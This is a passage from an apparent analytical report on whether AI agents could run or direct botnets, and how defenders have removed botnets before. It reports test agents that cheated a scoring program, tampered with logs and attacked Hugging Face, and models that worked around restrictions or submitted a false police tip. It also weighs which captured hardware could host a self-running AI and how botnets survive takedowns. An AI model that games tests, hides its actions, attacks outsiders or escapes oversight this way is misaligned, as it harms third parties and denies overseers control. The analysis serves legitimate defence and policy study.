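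US agencies have also been dealing with such attacks. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December the FBI followed with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. A Trump administration executive order has agencies use the new term, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI didn't name the targeted government bodies or announce any arrests.

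According to its notice, the agents make decisions quickly, change and retry requests that fail, and use newly discovered passwords. They often gain control of a system by combining several configuration mistakes that would be minor on their own.

These reports overtake Marcus Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks are "extremely rare".

### Old weaknesses, found faster

The agencies that report the rise also say that little about it is new. According to Martin, the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel", that the agents' tools didn't let attackers do anything they couldn't do otherwise, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA agrees that attackers are using the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more organisations. The common ways in that the Canadian centre lists are also familiar,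 and include weakly protected accounts, exposed systems and unpatched software.

Hutchins's advice to "do the basics" therefore holds up better than his estimate of how many attackers use AI. But a familiar weakness can become much more dangerous when attackers can search for it with little effort. Suppose a company has a thousand systems that strangers can reach and has forgotten to secure one. A human intruder might give up after trying fifty, but an agent can try them all and then do the same to the next company. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The FBI reports that ARTEX is especially good at exploiting systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and legacy services.

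Even if good practice could stop these attacks, people may not follow it. Slammer infected machines whose owners had had six months to install a patch.

For now the attacks are noisy, and both the NCSC and the Canadian centre think this makes them easier to detect, though both expect that this could change. Their evidence may be skewed, because agencies learn mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, and quieter agents would be missing from their reports. Investigators may also blame AI for some attacks that did not involve it, because they treat speed as one sign of an AI agent, and ordinary automated tools are also fast.

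A week after its November warning, the NCSC published a more urgent one, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two are consistent because the first covered attacks the NCSC had already seen, many of them using cheap models, while the second covered the progress of the most capable models. The attacks of autumn 2026 are a poor guide to what those models could do if attackers had them.

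### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had directed them to target the company. OpenAI was running them on a hacking test called ExploitGym, with its usual safeguards off. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the others.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

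About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They seem to have attacked it to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR thought this explained their behaviour better than an attempt to steal the answers.

That motive can support either side of the argument about Amodei's forecast. The agents showed no sign of seeking power, money or machines of their own. They were trying to do well on a test, and they sought information from Hugging Face. But this modest aim led hundreds of agents to attack an outside company for days.

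Roughly 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, and at least one refused because it judged what another agent was doing to be malicious. If developers knew why some agents refused and others didn't, they might be able to train more of them to refuse.

The three researchers spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's copy of their report (2026). OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident and could remove information from what they published. The researchers wrote that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also found that 7% of the agent transcripts they examined had false contents, so a developer cannot rely on the transcripts alone to learn what a swarm did.

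This case falls between delegated and independent operation on the autonomy scale. OpenAI set the original task, but the agents chose an outside target and organised the attack themselves. OpenAI supplied all of the agents' computing power, and they could not have continued without it.

### Claude on the wrong side of the fence

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar problems and found four incidents, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reported. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library where programmers download code. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. An internal research model attacked other outside systems.

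All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Like OpenAI's agents, they ran without the safeguards added to released models. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

These incidents are weaker evidence of a dangerous tendency than the Hugging Face break-in, since a model that attacks a website it believes to be imaginary is doing what its testers asked. But the incidents show how easily a human mistake can turn an exercise into a real attack. The PyPI upload is the most worrying, because a malicious package in a public repository can reach any programmer who installs it.

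In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. This happened during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

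In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which involved no hacking. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip did little harm, but the delay matters for any plan that relies on developers to notice and stop their own agents.

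Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also describes a monitor that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests run inside its own sandbox software, it found that models had used various configuration mistakes, but none had compromised an outside system as a result.

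Outsiders can struggle to tell a stray test from a deliberate attack. In September the AI research group Transluce identified attempts to break into Library and Archives Canada that resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Nichols (2026) reports in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* that Canada's security agency found "no indication" of a breach. The resemblance alone does not show who ran the agents or why.

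### How independent were the agents?

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the targets | Whose computing power | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | A state-backed group | The group | Anthropic's, through the group's accounts | Delegated, with people approving key steps |
| ARTEX attacks, 2026 | Criminals and state-backed groups | People, with agents helping to find candidates | Mostly AI providers', sometimes through illegal resellers | Delegated |
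| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI set the test, and the agents added the aim of learning how it was scored | The agents | OpenAI's | Between delegated and independent |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests, 2026 | Anthropic and its testing partner | Unclear | Anthropic's | Delegated |
| Claude's unintended actions on websites, 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Claude, at least in part | Anthropic's | Delegated, but beyond what the staff intended |

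None of these cases shows an agent building a botnet and keeping it for itself. In the ARTEX attacks, intruders kept access to some of the systems they broke into, but they did so for the people running the attack. In November the Canadian centre still judged that cyberattacks were "not yet fully autonomous".

The Hugging Face agents chose a victim that nobody had given them, so they had more of the independence that Amodei fears than the criminals' agents did. But the criminals could switch models if a provider cut them off, whereas OpenAI's agents depended on a single company's hardware. An agent keeping its own botnet would need both the initiative to choose victims and computing power that no provider could withdraw.

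## Whether captured machines could run an AI

An AI agent that ran on captured machines would have computing power that no provider could withdraw. Johnson reported that Matt Tait thinks Anthropic's best models could never run this way, because they need machines found almost only in data centres. Zhou and Freeman think small models may soon be able to run on captured household devices. Both views could be right, because they concern models of very different sizes, and a model's size largely determines which machines can run it.

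### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to read a model's parameters again for each token it produces. Most AI models run on graphics processors, chips first developed for video games. Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for serving LLMs* explains that the weights must stay in the graphics processor's own memory while the model is answering requests. A simple formula gives the approximate space they need:

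memory needed ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each of a model's parameters in two bytes, so a model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes (GB) of memory plus some working space, according to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. Rounding each parameter to half a byte cuts the requirement to a quarter, but Modular warns that this compression may make a model less accurate.

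At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB and a model with a trillion needs 2,000 GB. Compressed to half a byte, they need 13.5 GB and 500 GB. The machines in this table have fairly typical amounts of memory:

| Machine | Fast memory | 27 billion parameters | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | 0.5 GB | Far too large | Far too large |
| Gaming computer | 16 GB on its graphics card | Fits only if compressed | Far too large |
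| Data-centre server | 640 GB across eight processors | Fits easily | Fits only if compressed |

The router would need 27 times its memory to hold even the compressed version of the smaller model. The gaming computer could hold that version with about 2.5 GB to spare, which is not much for an agent that has to keep track of a long task. The gaming computer would need about 31 times its memory to hold the compressed trillion-parameter model.

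A machine can sometimes run a model that doesn't fit in its memory by reading it from disk, but this is extremely slow. At half a gigabyte per second, reading a 13.5 GB model takes 27 seconds. If the model needs all its parameters for every token, writing a 100-token command would take 45 minutes. The Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target.

The cheap TV boxes that Zhou and Freeman have in mind fall between the router and the gaming computer in memory. A box with 2 GB could hold a model of at most four billion parameters, even if it used its memory for nothing else. A model that small may not be skilled enough to break into the next box.

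Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A guide from NAIRR, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power, estimates that training a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 280 GB, 20 times what Raschka's example needs to run. Some methods of slightly adjusting a model need less memory. Still, an AI running on gaming computers would probably have to wait for somebody to release a better model, because it could not train one there.

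### What small devices are good for

Captured routers and cameras can still flood websites with traffic and disguise where traffic comes from, since neither task takes much memory. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that the disguise works because internet services generally assume that a person is using a home internet address.

The number of devices in a botnet is a very poor guide to how much AI it could run. A botnet with twice as many similar devices can send about twice as much traffic, but each copy of a model needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. If Kimwolf's devices had all been home routers, none could have run the 27-billion-parameter model on its own.

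### AI computers that strangers can use

We know some machines can run a model because they already do. SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, worked with Censys and found 175,108 computers in 130 countries over 293 days that ran models through a program called Ollama and were open to anyone on the internet.

Most of the captured machines would be of little use to an AI that needed somewhere reliable to run. The researchers saw 36% of them only once. A steady core of about 23,000, roughly 1% of the size of the Kimwolf botnet, produced most of the activity. About 5,000 machines were both capable and usually online, with an average uptime of 87%.

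The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and nearly three-quarters of the models were compressed to about half a byte per parameter, so a typical one needed 4 to 7 GB. SentinelLABS recorded only which models the computers had, so some computers could probably run bigger ones. The count also covers only one program and leaves out machines with powerful graphics processors that nobody uses for AI.

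These computers were exposed, but not necessarily captured. A stranger could send requests to the model while the owner paid for the electricity. That access is useful for writing spam, but an agent would need control of the machine to install itself there.

### Stolen processors

Criminals have taken control of much more powerful machines. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* describes how attackers secretly used AI clusters, groups of machines that share AI work, to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers found more than 230,000 servers exposed to the internet that ran Ray, the software the attackers exploited, up from a few thousand when they discovered the first such campaign in March 2024. The 230,000 figure counts exposed servers, whether or not they were hijacked, and does not show how many had graphics processors.

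This case weakens Tait's claim of "zero chance". He is right that the best models need data-centre hardware, but criminals have captured and used such hardware. The code-sharing site GitLab removed the criminals' files on 5 November 2025, but they quickly moved elsewhere.

But mining is an easier use of stolen processors than running a leading model. Mining software is small and can earn money on any hardware it is installed on, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs a server with at least 500 GB of fast memory, and someone has to copy the model's files onto it. For a private model, that means first stealing the files from its developer. The ShadowRay attackers did none of this, so their campaign is good evidence that processor time can be stolen but only weak evidence that an AI could run itself on machines it captured.

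### Resold access to commercial models

It is often easier to steal access to a model that is already running. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group Storm-2139 used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. The group altered what the services would do and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft then obtained a court order and seized a website the group depended on.

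The trade continued. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, by attackers looking for access they could sell. According to Techzine, that came to 972 attacks a day, and the marketplace behind them offered cut-price access to more than 30 AI providers. The sessions measure attempts rather than successful thefts, since breaking into a decoy gains the attackers nothing. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, but the NCSC's November warning about illegal resellers supports their account.

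An attacker with stolen credentials can use a top model without having hardware that could run it, but only until the provider notices the theft and cancels the credentials.

### Are smaller models good enough?

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared open-weight and private models on a cybersecurity version of its index of AI ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best private models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give some of the scores:

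| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Private | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 160 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Private | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Private | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Private | 171 |

They caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Epoch's estimate overlaps with the July estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

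The gap is smaller for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best private models and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch's figure is the better one to use here because a model can evidently catch up in general ability sooner than in hacking.

GLM-5.3 is already capable enough to be a concern. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch also found the model highly capable in its own tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled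 test the model studied patches that had not yet reached users and produced working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

But GLM-5.3 is also very large, with 753 billion parameters according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). By the formula, it needs about 1,500 GB at two bytes per parameter and about 377 GB at half a byte. The model saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each token, but a machine still needs all of them available. It would fit on the data-centre server in the table only if compressed, and it would be far too large for a gaming computer.

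Tait's objection therefore applies to the best open-weight model almost as much as to Anthropic's models. An attacker can download GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission, but still needs a very expensive machine to run it. The gap between the best private models and whatever could run on a hijacked home computer must therefore be wider than "six to seven months".

But many attacks don't need a model as good as GLM-5.3. Palisade's chain of copies used a model with 27 billion parameters, and the Toronto worm's model fits in 80 GB of memory. Guan and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had underestimated such models, which know less than larger ones but reason well enough to attack a network.

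Small models are also improving. Zhou and Freeman predict that these models will match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026. If so, a gaming computer could soon run a model that can complete every step, at least in simplified tests. But a model small enough to run on a router with half a gigabyte of memory is unlikely to be a competent hacker any time soon.

The reply is convincing for neglected machines with good graphics cards, but these are a small part of the internet. In the Toronto network, five of the 33 machines represented computers with graphics processors. The share is surely far lower among the devices that botnets usually capture, since most are routers, cameras and TV boxes.

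Data-centre hardware is becoming more common, but it is concentrated in a few places. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This concentration supports John Thickstun's doubt that a leading model could keep reappearing in countries beyond the reach of those trying to stop it.

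### Living on captured machines or directing them

An AI does not have to run on a botnet to control it. Criminals have long directed captured cameras from a separate command server, and an AI agent could do the same from a rented computer or through an AI company's service. The cameras would only have to carry out commands, so their limited memory would not matter.

| Where the model runs | Relation to the botnet | Largest model it could use | Closest evidence so far |
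|---|---|---|---|
| Captured TV box | Lives on it | A few billion parameters | Simplified tests by Anthropic |
| Captured gaming computer | Lives on it | About 27 billion, compressed | Palisade's chain of copies, on rented servers |
| Captured data-centre server | Lives on it | The best open-weight models, compressed | Criminals stole AI clusters for mining |
| Rented computer | Directs it | Any open-weight model | Attacks with cheap open models |
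| AI company's computers | Directs it | The company's best models | The 2025 spying campaign and the Hugging Face break-in |

People on both sides of the argument often blur this distinction. The hardware problem Tait raises is serious for an AI that runs on captured machines, but hardly affects one that only directs them. The running costs Rob T. Lee raises matter mainly for an AI that directs a botnet from hardware somebody has to pay for.

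Those costs may not limit the AI much. Finding a flaw costs the same whether a hundred machines have it or a million, so an AI that had to reason only once per flaw could be cheap to run. The Toronto worm reasoned at length about every machine, which would be prohibitively expensive across millions of devices unless it used stolen computing power.

Every attack on a real organisation described so far belongs in the bottom two rows. An AI-directed botnet is therefore the more realistic danger at present, and it could use much better models than an AI running on household devices. But the AI's owner, or the company renting out its servers, could switch it off. Amodei's word "persistent" fits an AI that runs on captured machines much better, but the evidence for that kind of AI is the weakest.

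### What would settle the question

Two measurements would largely settle whether an AI could run on captured machines. One is the size of the smallest model that can reliably spread across a network where most machines are secure and somebody is watching. The formula would convert that size into an amount of memory. The Palisade and Toronto tests used small enough models, but every target was vulnerable and nobody interfered.

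The other is the number of poorly protected machines that have that much fast memory and stay switched on. The closest existing counts don't measure this. SentinelLABS counted computers that were running a model, and botnet researchers count captured devices but don't report how much AI those devices could run. Security companies and internet providers could find out by recording the memory and graphics processors of the infected machines they already clean up.

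The number of captured machines that could run an AI depends heavily on how many have a capable graphics card. Nokia estimates that about 100 million home devices are compromised. If one in a thousand had a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, 100,000 machines could each hold a compressed 27-billion-parameter model, enough for a sizeable botnet in which every machine runs an AI. If the share were one in a million, only 100 machines could hold the model.

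## Whether defenders could find and remove an AI-run botnet

Ciaran Martin complained that Amodei had not explained how a botnet of AI agents would escape law enforcement. Police, software companies and internet providers have been breaking up botnets for almost 20 years, so his objection can be tested against a long record. Defenders have often cut botnets off from their controllers soon after starting to act, but they have been much worse at cleaning the infected machines.

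### Conficker

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows, outside its usual monthly schedule because attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The Conficker worm appeared 29 days later. Overnight, one research institute saw break-in attempts on its monitoring network rise from about 3,000 to 115,000 an hour, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. One security company estimated that about 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. The worm infected computers of the British, French and German armed forces.

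Earlier botnets had received orders through a few dozen fixed domains (website names), which defenders had learned to block. Machines infected with Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domains every day and checked them for instructions. Conficker's author could reach the botnet by registering any one of these, so defenders had to block all 250 each day.

Researchers worked out how the worm calculated its lists of domains, so they could predict future lists. In early 2009 Microsoft, security companies, academics and the registries that run domain endings such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group to register the domains first. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed to register the names ending in .cn. By 12 February, when the group announced itself, it had registered every domain on the worm's lists for the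 next ten days.

The author responded within days. A version found on 16 February could receive updates without using the domains. Soon after, another version chose from 50,000 domains a day across more than 100 domain endings and let infected machines update one another. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help, and many of its members had other jobs and worked on this at night and on weekends. On two days in March they missed a domain. The author moved nearly a million machines to the new version.

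Even so, the working group kept Conficker's author from reaching most of the botnet. Estimates of its size range from five million machines to a peak of 15 million, several times the size of Kimwolf. Its main known use was to sell fake antivirus software in April 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million people bought the software, at $50 to $100 each. Almost everyone the Rendon Group interviewed credited the working group with preventing worse harm. They are probably right, but Conficker's author doesn't seem to have tried very hard to do more, and the publicity may have been a deterrent.

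### The infections that remained

The working group thought its biggest failure was leaving machines infected. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million were still infected six years after the outbreak, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet years earlier. That was more than Mirai had at its peak. In a typical country, the number of infected machines fell by about 37% a year, so it took around 18 months to halve. In many countries, people were replacing old Windows computers faster than that.

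Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help people clean infected computers, but these had no visible effect on Conficker. This may not have been a fair test, because internet providers had little reason to spend money removing a botnet that nobody controlled. But two North American providers that did warn their customers found that some ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Hadi Asghari said the remaining victims "might remain infected forever", as quoted in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*.

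Finland did better. Its government and main internet providers had been notifying victims and helping with clean-up since 2005, and its infection rates stayed low for years.

Abandoned infections still matter, because a machine that catches one worm is often vulnerable to others. About 15% of the addresses infected by GameoverZeus, a newer criminal botnet, also had Conficker. A stricter day-by-day comparison found a 6% overlap, which is high for two infections that were each rare.

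### Botnets that came back

A botnet can recover when defenders stop working on it. In late 2008 a hosting company closed, which cut off Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets. The security company FireEye then registered the domains that Srizbi's machines were looking for, but ran short of money after about two weeks, and the criminals regained control.

Emotet took longer to return. Police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021, and it was back by November. Marcus Hutchins describes on MalwareTech how Emotet stole its victims' email and sent malicious messages to their contacts, sometimes as replies to real conversations. This exploited people's trust in one another rather than a software flaw, so patches alone could not have stopped it.

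On 19 March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, reported that their targets included US Department of Defense websites. American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

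Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported command servers were still active soon after the operation. But within four months, the number of reported servers was more than double what it had been before the operation. Censys treats these figures as a rough guide because they come from a public database that anyone in the security community can contribute to. Some of the increase may have come from people looking harder for a botnet that had just been in the news.

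Other evidence points to a recovery. Nokia, which took part in the operation, found that servers controlling residential proxies had moved elsewhere and returned to their earlier numbers within weeks. Censys counted devices that exposed the maintenance feature Kimwolf exploited. The count fell immediately after the operation but has since returned to nearly its level of a year earlier. Kimwolf did not recover as a single botnet, but the smaller botnets that replaced it had many devices to compete for.

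### What each kind of removal depends on

Defenders have several ways to act against a botnet, and an AI controller would affect some of them much more than others.

| Action | Needs a central point? | Needs a human suspect? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize command servers | Yes | No | Aisuru, 2026 |
| Take over domains | Yes | No | Conficker, 2009 |
| Arrest the operator | No | Yes | Kimwolf, 2026 |
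| Delete malware remotely under a court order | No | No | KV-botnet, 2023–24 |
| Have internet providers block traffic or warn customers | No | No | Finland's clean-up scheme |
| Update or replace devices | No | No | Deutsche Telekom's routers, 2016 |

Seizing servers and taking over domains are the quickest ways to disrupt a large botnet, because defenders don't have to touch the infected machines. These methods need cooperation between countries, since a court's authority usually ends at its country's border. Providers can act even when a botnet has no central point to seize, much as they can withdraw a false route, but each can act only on its own network. Updates can fix the underlying weakness, but they have to reach every device.

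A botnet with no central server to seize can survive an attempt to shut it down, as Mozi did. It appeared in 2019 and infected home routers, video recorders and similar devices, which passed the malware and its instructions to one another. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to shut it down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of about 17,000 a day for 2022.

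Nobody appeared to be running the Mozi botnet any more. Infected devices were repeating old instructions and exploiting old flaws. Half the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, so Mozi survived by constantly reinfecting devices. This is good evidence that a botnet can keep running after its controllers leave and after an attempt to shut it down. But the surviving botnet was less than 1% of the size of Kimwolf.

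### If an AI is in control

A botnet that an AI directs from a rented computer still has a central point of failure. If the computer's owner switches it off and no other copy of the AI is running, nothing is left to rebuild the botnet. Human criminals are harder to stop this way, because they can lose every server and rent new ones the next day.

An AI that runs on the captured machines is a harder problem. When the working group cut off Conficker's author, the infected machines were left without orders. A capable AI running on some of those machines could have given the orders itself. This is the best argument for taking seriously Zhou and Freeman's warning about a botnet with no central point.

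Few captured devices have enough memory to run the AI model. Defenders could stop the AI by finding those few, even if millions of infected cameras remained. Those machines might also be easier to notice. Conficker stayed hidden partly by using little of a computer's capacity, whereas a capable model would take up most of a gaming computer's graphics memory.

Arrests would be useless against an AI that nobody was directing, but defenders can contain a botnet without them. The working group contained Conficker without knowing who had written it. Not knowing who was responsible could cause more trouble between governments. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because it would affect how other countries responded.

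An AI might also adapt faster than Conficker's author, who needed only days or weeks to respond to the working group. The group kept up because its researchers analysed each new version quickly. Several members told the Rendon Group that an analysis taking six months would have come far too late. AI could also speed up the defenders' analysis, but not necessarily their negotiations with more than 100 registries.

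DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* ("How frightening is Amodei's 'botnet' really?", 2026), a Chinese column, argues that an AI that copies itself could spread faster than people can remove it. Its example is a German-language wiki that agents believed to be OpenAI's had been using to exchange test answers, as researchers reported in September. Administrators deleted about 100 of the agents' pages a day, while the agents created about 400. The comparison is limited, because the administrators were not a security team and the agents, if they were OpenAI's, depended on computers that OpenAI could have switched off.

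### Last resorts

RAND, an American research organisation, has also examined what the US government could do if ordinary methods failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

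The most destructive option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged the electronics the AI was using. Vermeer calculated that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can know how well the pulse would work without trying it. The pulse could also cripple power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

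Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But banks, emergency services, industrial plants and armed forces also depend on the internet. A government would need to control organisations all over the world at the same time, and network operators' monitoring systems would probably detect the disruption and begin to reverse it. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

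His third option was to release other AI programs that would use up the computing power the rogue AI needed or find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the others, partly because defenders could give their programs whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its hardware. But such programs don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too.

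He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, which makes preventing a crisis more important, and that governments need to plan together before one happens. His assessment doesn't cover more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he deliberately left out but considers likely to be critical to any overall strategy. These measures are the most likely to work against an AI that needs powerful hardware.

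The analysis also raises a problem for Amodei's forecast. If the US government would struggle to control enough networks to shut the internet down, a swarm of agents would probably struggle to control enough of them to take it over. A swarm could break the law and work in secret, as Salt Typhoon did, but it would lose that secrecy once it began to disrupt traffic.

### Containment and patching at speed

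Defenders can't act quickly if they have to wait for one another. Hutchins points out that CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes is the time a company has to contain an intruder, though it is often treated as the time a security team has to notice one. In many companies, the team that spots an intruder can't disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password until it has consulted other departments, which can take days.

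Using AI to read security alerts faster does little to shorten that delay. Hutchins estimates that current models would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes just to process attack data as long as his article. The fastest recorded breakout took 27 seconds. Isolating the machine automatically, as Hutchins recommends, can be much quicker because it doesn't require an AI model or a meeting. A false alarm would disconnect a machine that hasn't been compromised, so automatic isolation makes most sense for activity that is almost never legitimate, such as copying stored passwords out of a computer's memory.

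Hutchins wrote that nobody had yet established whether AI defences could beat a real AI attacker. Defenders can now learn from the real attacks of autumn 2026.

AI can also help programmers find and patch flaws, but it can help attackers study those patches. In August Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains open-source software, reported that somebody began probing his website for a flaw about ten minutes after its fix became public, according to DoNews. It isn't clear whether an AI was responsible. In Madhavapeddy's own local test, an AI model took less than a minute to write a working attack. By contrast, Conficker's first victims had four weeks to install Microsoft's patch before the attack.

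Getting patches installed is more urgent than writing them faster. On many household devices, the owner cannot repair one faulty software component, because the manufacturer supplies all the software as a single package and the device accepts only packages with the manufacturer's digital signature. An AI might write a good fix for a 2010 router in minutes, but the owner could not install it if the manufacturer had stopped issuing updates.

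Computers that update themselves are much better protected. Asghari and colleagues found that, other things being equal, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many Conficker infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with low rates. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned automatic updates off. The researchers recommend installing security updates by default on every machine, licensed or not.

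### Quick removal and long survival

Judging by past botnets, defenders can take most of a botnet away from its controller within days or weeks if it has a central point of control and they are already organised to act. But organising can be slow. More than two months passed between Conficker's appearance and the working group's announcement, long enough for a hostile swarm to do a great deal of harm. Even after defenders succeed, some infections last for years, and criminals can use the same weak devices to build new botnets.

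The longest-lasting infections are mostly on machines that nobody monitors. Conficker survived on computers whose owners ignored warnings, and Mozi on neglected household devices. But a takeover would mean holding networks that people use all day, whose operators have strong reasons to remove the botnet. An AI-run botnet could therefore last for years without coming close to controlling the internet.

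How much such a remnant could do is less certain. Conficker's leftover machines could do little more than spread the worm, but an AI on a few thousand forgotten computers might find a new flaw and use it to spread again. No one has yet had to remove a self-replicating AI from real people's devices, so the history of botnets is only a partial guide.
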